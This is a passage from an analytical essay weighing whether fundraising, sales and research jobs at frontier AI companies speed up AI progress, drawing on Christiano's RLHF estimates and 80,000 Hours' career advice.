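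Christiano and a critic disagreed about whether ChatGPT had needed RLHF. Christiano thought that training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked about as well, and that a different team, led by John Schulman, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. He cited comparisons of two earlier OpenAI models, which showed a real but modest difference between the one trained with RLHF and the one trained without it. The critic pointed to Bing's first chatbot as a product that failed without RLHF, but this relied on an outsider's guess about how the chatbot had been trained. Christiano's comparisons are therefore better evidence, although the two models may also have differed in other ways.

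They disagreed less about the size of the effect. The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, which would make $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano estimated that such an increase could bring artificial general intelligence forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. The formula used for the fundraiser gives 4 to 11 days for a lasting increase. Christiano estimated the effect of the whole ChatGPT release, including its influence on competitors, at one to four weeks.

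The critic thought the $10 billion would speed up progress three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general AI. This assumption raises the formula's result to between two and seven weeks.

The result depends even more on which investment total is used. If ChatGPT accounted for $10 billion of the $25.2 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2023, its launch increased such investment by about two thirds, and the formula gives almost four months. This is probably too high, because the total excludes what Google and Microsoft spent from their own revenue. Still, Christiano's estimate of a few weeks depends heavily on a broad definition of AI investment.

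If a product as widely noticed as ChatGPT sped up AI progress by weeks or months, an ordinary marketing campaign for a later model would probably have a far smaller effect.

Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference overall. Christiano disagreed, saying that doing something sooner matters and is the main effect of most work in science and engineering.

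### Commercial staff compared with researchers

Capabilities researchers affect progress more directly. One of the anonymous advisers noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add only 1/6,000 to the total. If all of them contributed equally, that person would bring progress forward by about an hour and a half for each year of work. Because discoveries accumulate, the gain would reach about 15 hours after ten years, whereas the fundraiser's lead would stay the same size.

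Individuals can differ greatly from the average. Another adviser stressed that a few top researchers and engineers are responsible for much of the progress, and most people at an academic conference do not work on frontier models. At a developer with 1,000 equally productive researchers, each would speed up the company's progress by almost nine hours a year. A third adviser imagined a single brilliant insight that brought general AI forward by six months. To match that, a fundraiser would have to multiply a developer's budget by about 2.2, which only a chief executive or a very senior colleague could plausibly do.

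Fundraising may still speed up progress more than some technical jobs. 80,000 Hours thinks that training larger models on more data speeds up progress the most, and that improving finished models or building applications does so less. Larger models cost more to train, so a successful fundraiser directly supports the work that 80,000 Hours considers most dangerous. A salesperson usually supports it less, because part of the revenue pays for serving customers.

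A junior researcher can also learn skills that are useful for later safety work. The adviser who warned about fundraising and hype saw this as a reason to accept some technical jobs at AI companies, but doubted that fundraising or publicity work would teach similar skills.

Safety researchers can also help a company's sales, as RLHF did. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, accepted on The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* in May 2026 that safety research sometimes speeds up AI. He said the question was whether its benefits made up for that, and that a world without such research also seemed frightening. A safety researcher who increases revenue may also have made the product safer, while a salesperson who increases it by the same amount usually brings no comparable benefit, unless the company's success is itself good for safety.

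Ellen thinks safety research at these companies does more harm than good. He argues that it helps them build products they can sell, and that looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, influence politicians and attract customers. In his view, safety staff therefore help market the company, whether or not they intend to. This is plausible, but he does not estimate how many customers or recruits a company gains this way, and some safety work slows releases.

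### Working for a more careful company

The case for commercial jobs is strongest at a company much more careful than its competitors. If such a company needs revenue to stay at the frontier and influence the others, as Anthropic claims, its sales staff help reduce the risk. 80,000 Hours accepts this reasoning for a sufficiently responsible company. Todd said that helping a safety-conscious company win should not "be entirely ruled out as a strategy".

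One of the anonymous advisers called people who act on this idea "extremely irresponsible". Ellen noted that employees of three competing companies could all use the same argument to justify moving faster, but they cannot all work for the most careful one.

Whether this work adds to the risk depends largely on where the money comes from. A salesperson who persuades a bank to switch from a careless developer to a careful one moves revenue to the safer company and may not speed up the industry. A campaign that persuades people to invest in AI for the first time increases total investment and may help careless companies too. On this reasoning, competing for existing customers is easier to defend than creating general excitement about AI. Even so, the rival that loses the customer may rush its next model to win it back.

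Applicants also have to judge which company is more careful, and the answer can change. In August 2024, 80,000 Hours cited a ranking by AI Lab Watch, a site that compares developers' safety practices. The ranking put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third, but Anthropic has since dropped its general commitment to pause. 80,000 Hours also warned that commercial pressure would make the companies behave more alike, which weakens the case for promoting any one of them.

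Todd advised people to question their motives if they conclude that they can do the most good in a well-paid job at a famous company. He suggested that they agree with candid friends on what would make them reconsider, and put it in writing. His advice was sensible, though the episode carried an advertisement for Claude. Commercial staff have particular reason to follow the advice, because many own shares that gain value when their publicity succeeds.

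Todd attributes much of the disagreement about these jobs to how likely people think a catastrophe is. People who consider it very likely and have little hope for safety research tend to think only a long pause can help, so they believe a successful salesperson at any frontier developer makes matters worse. People who expect AI to arrive soon whatever they do, and think humanity will probably survive it, care more about which company is ahead.
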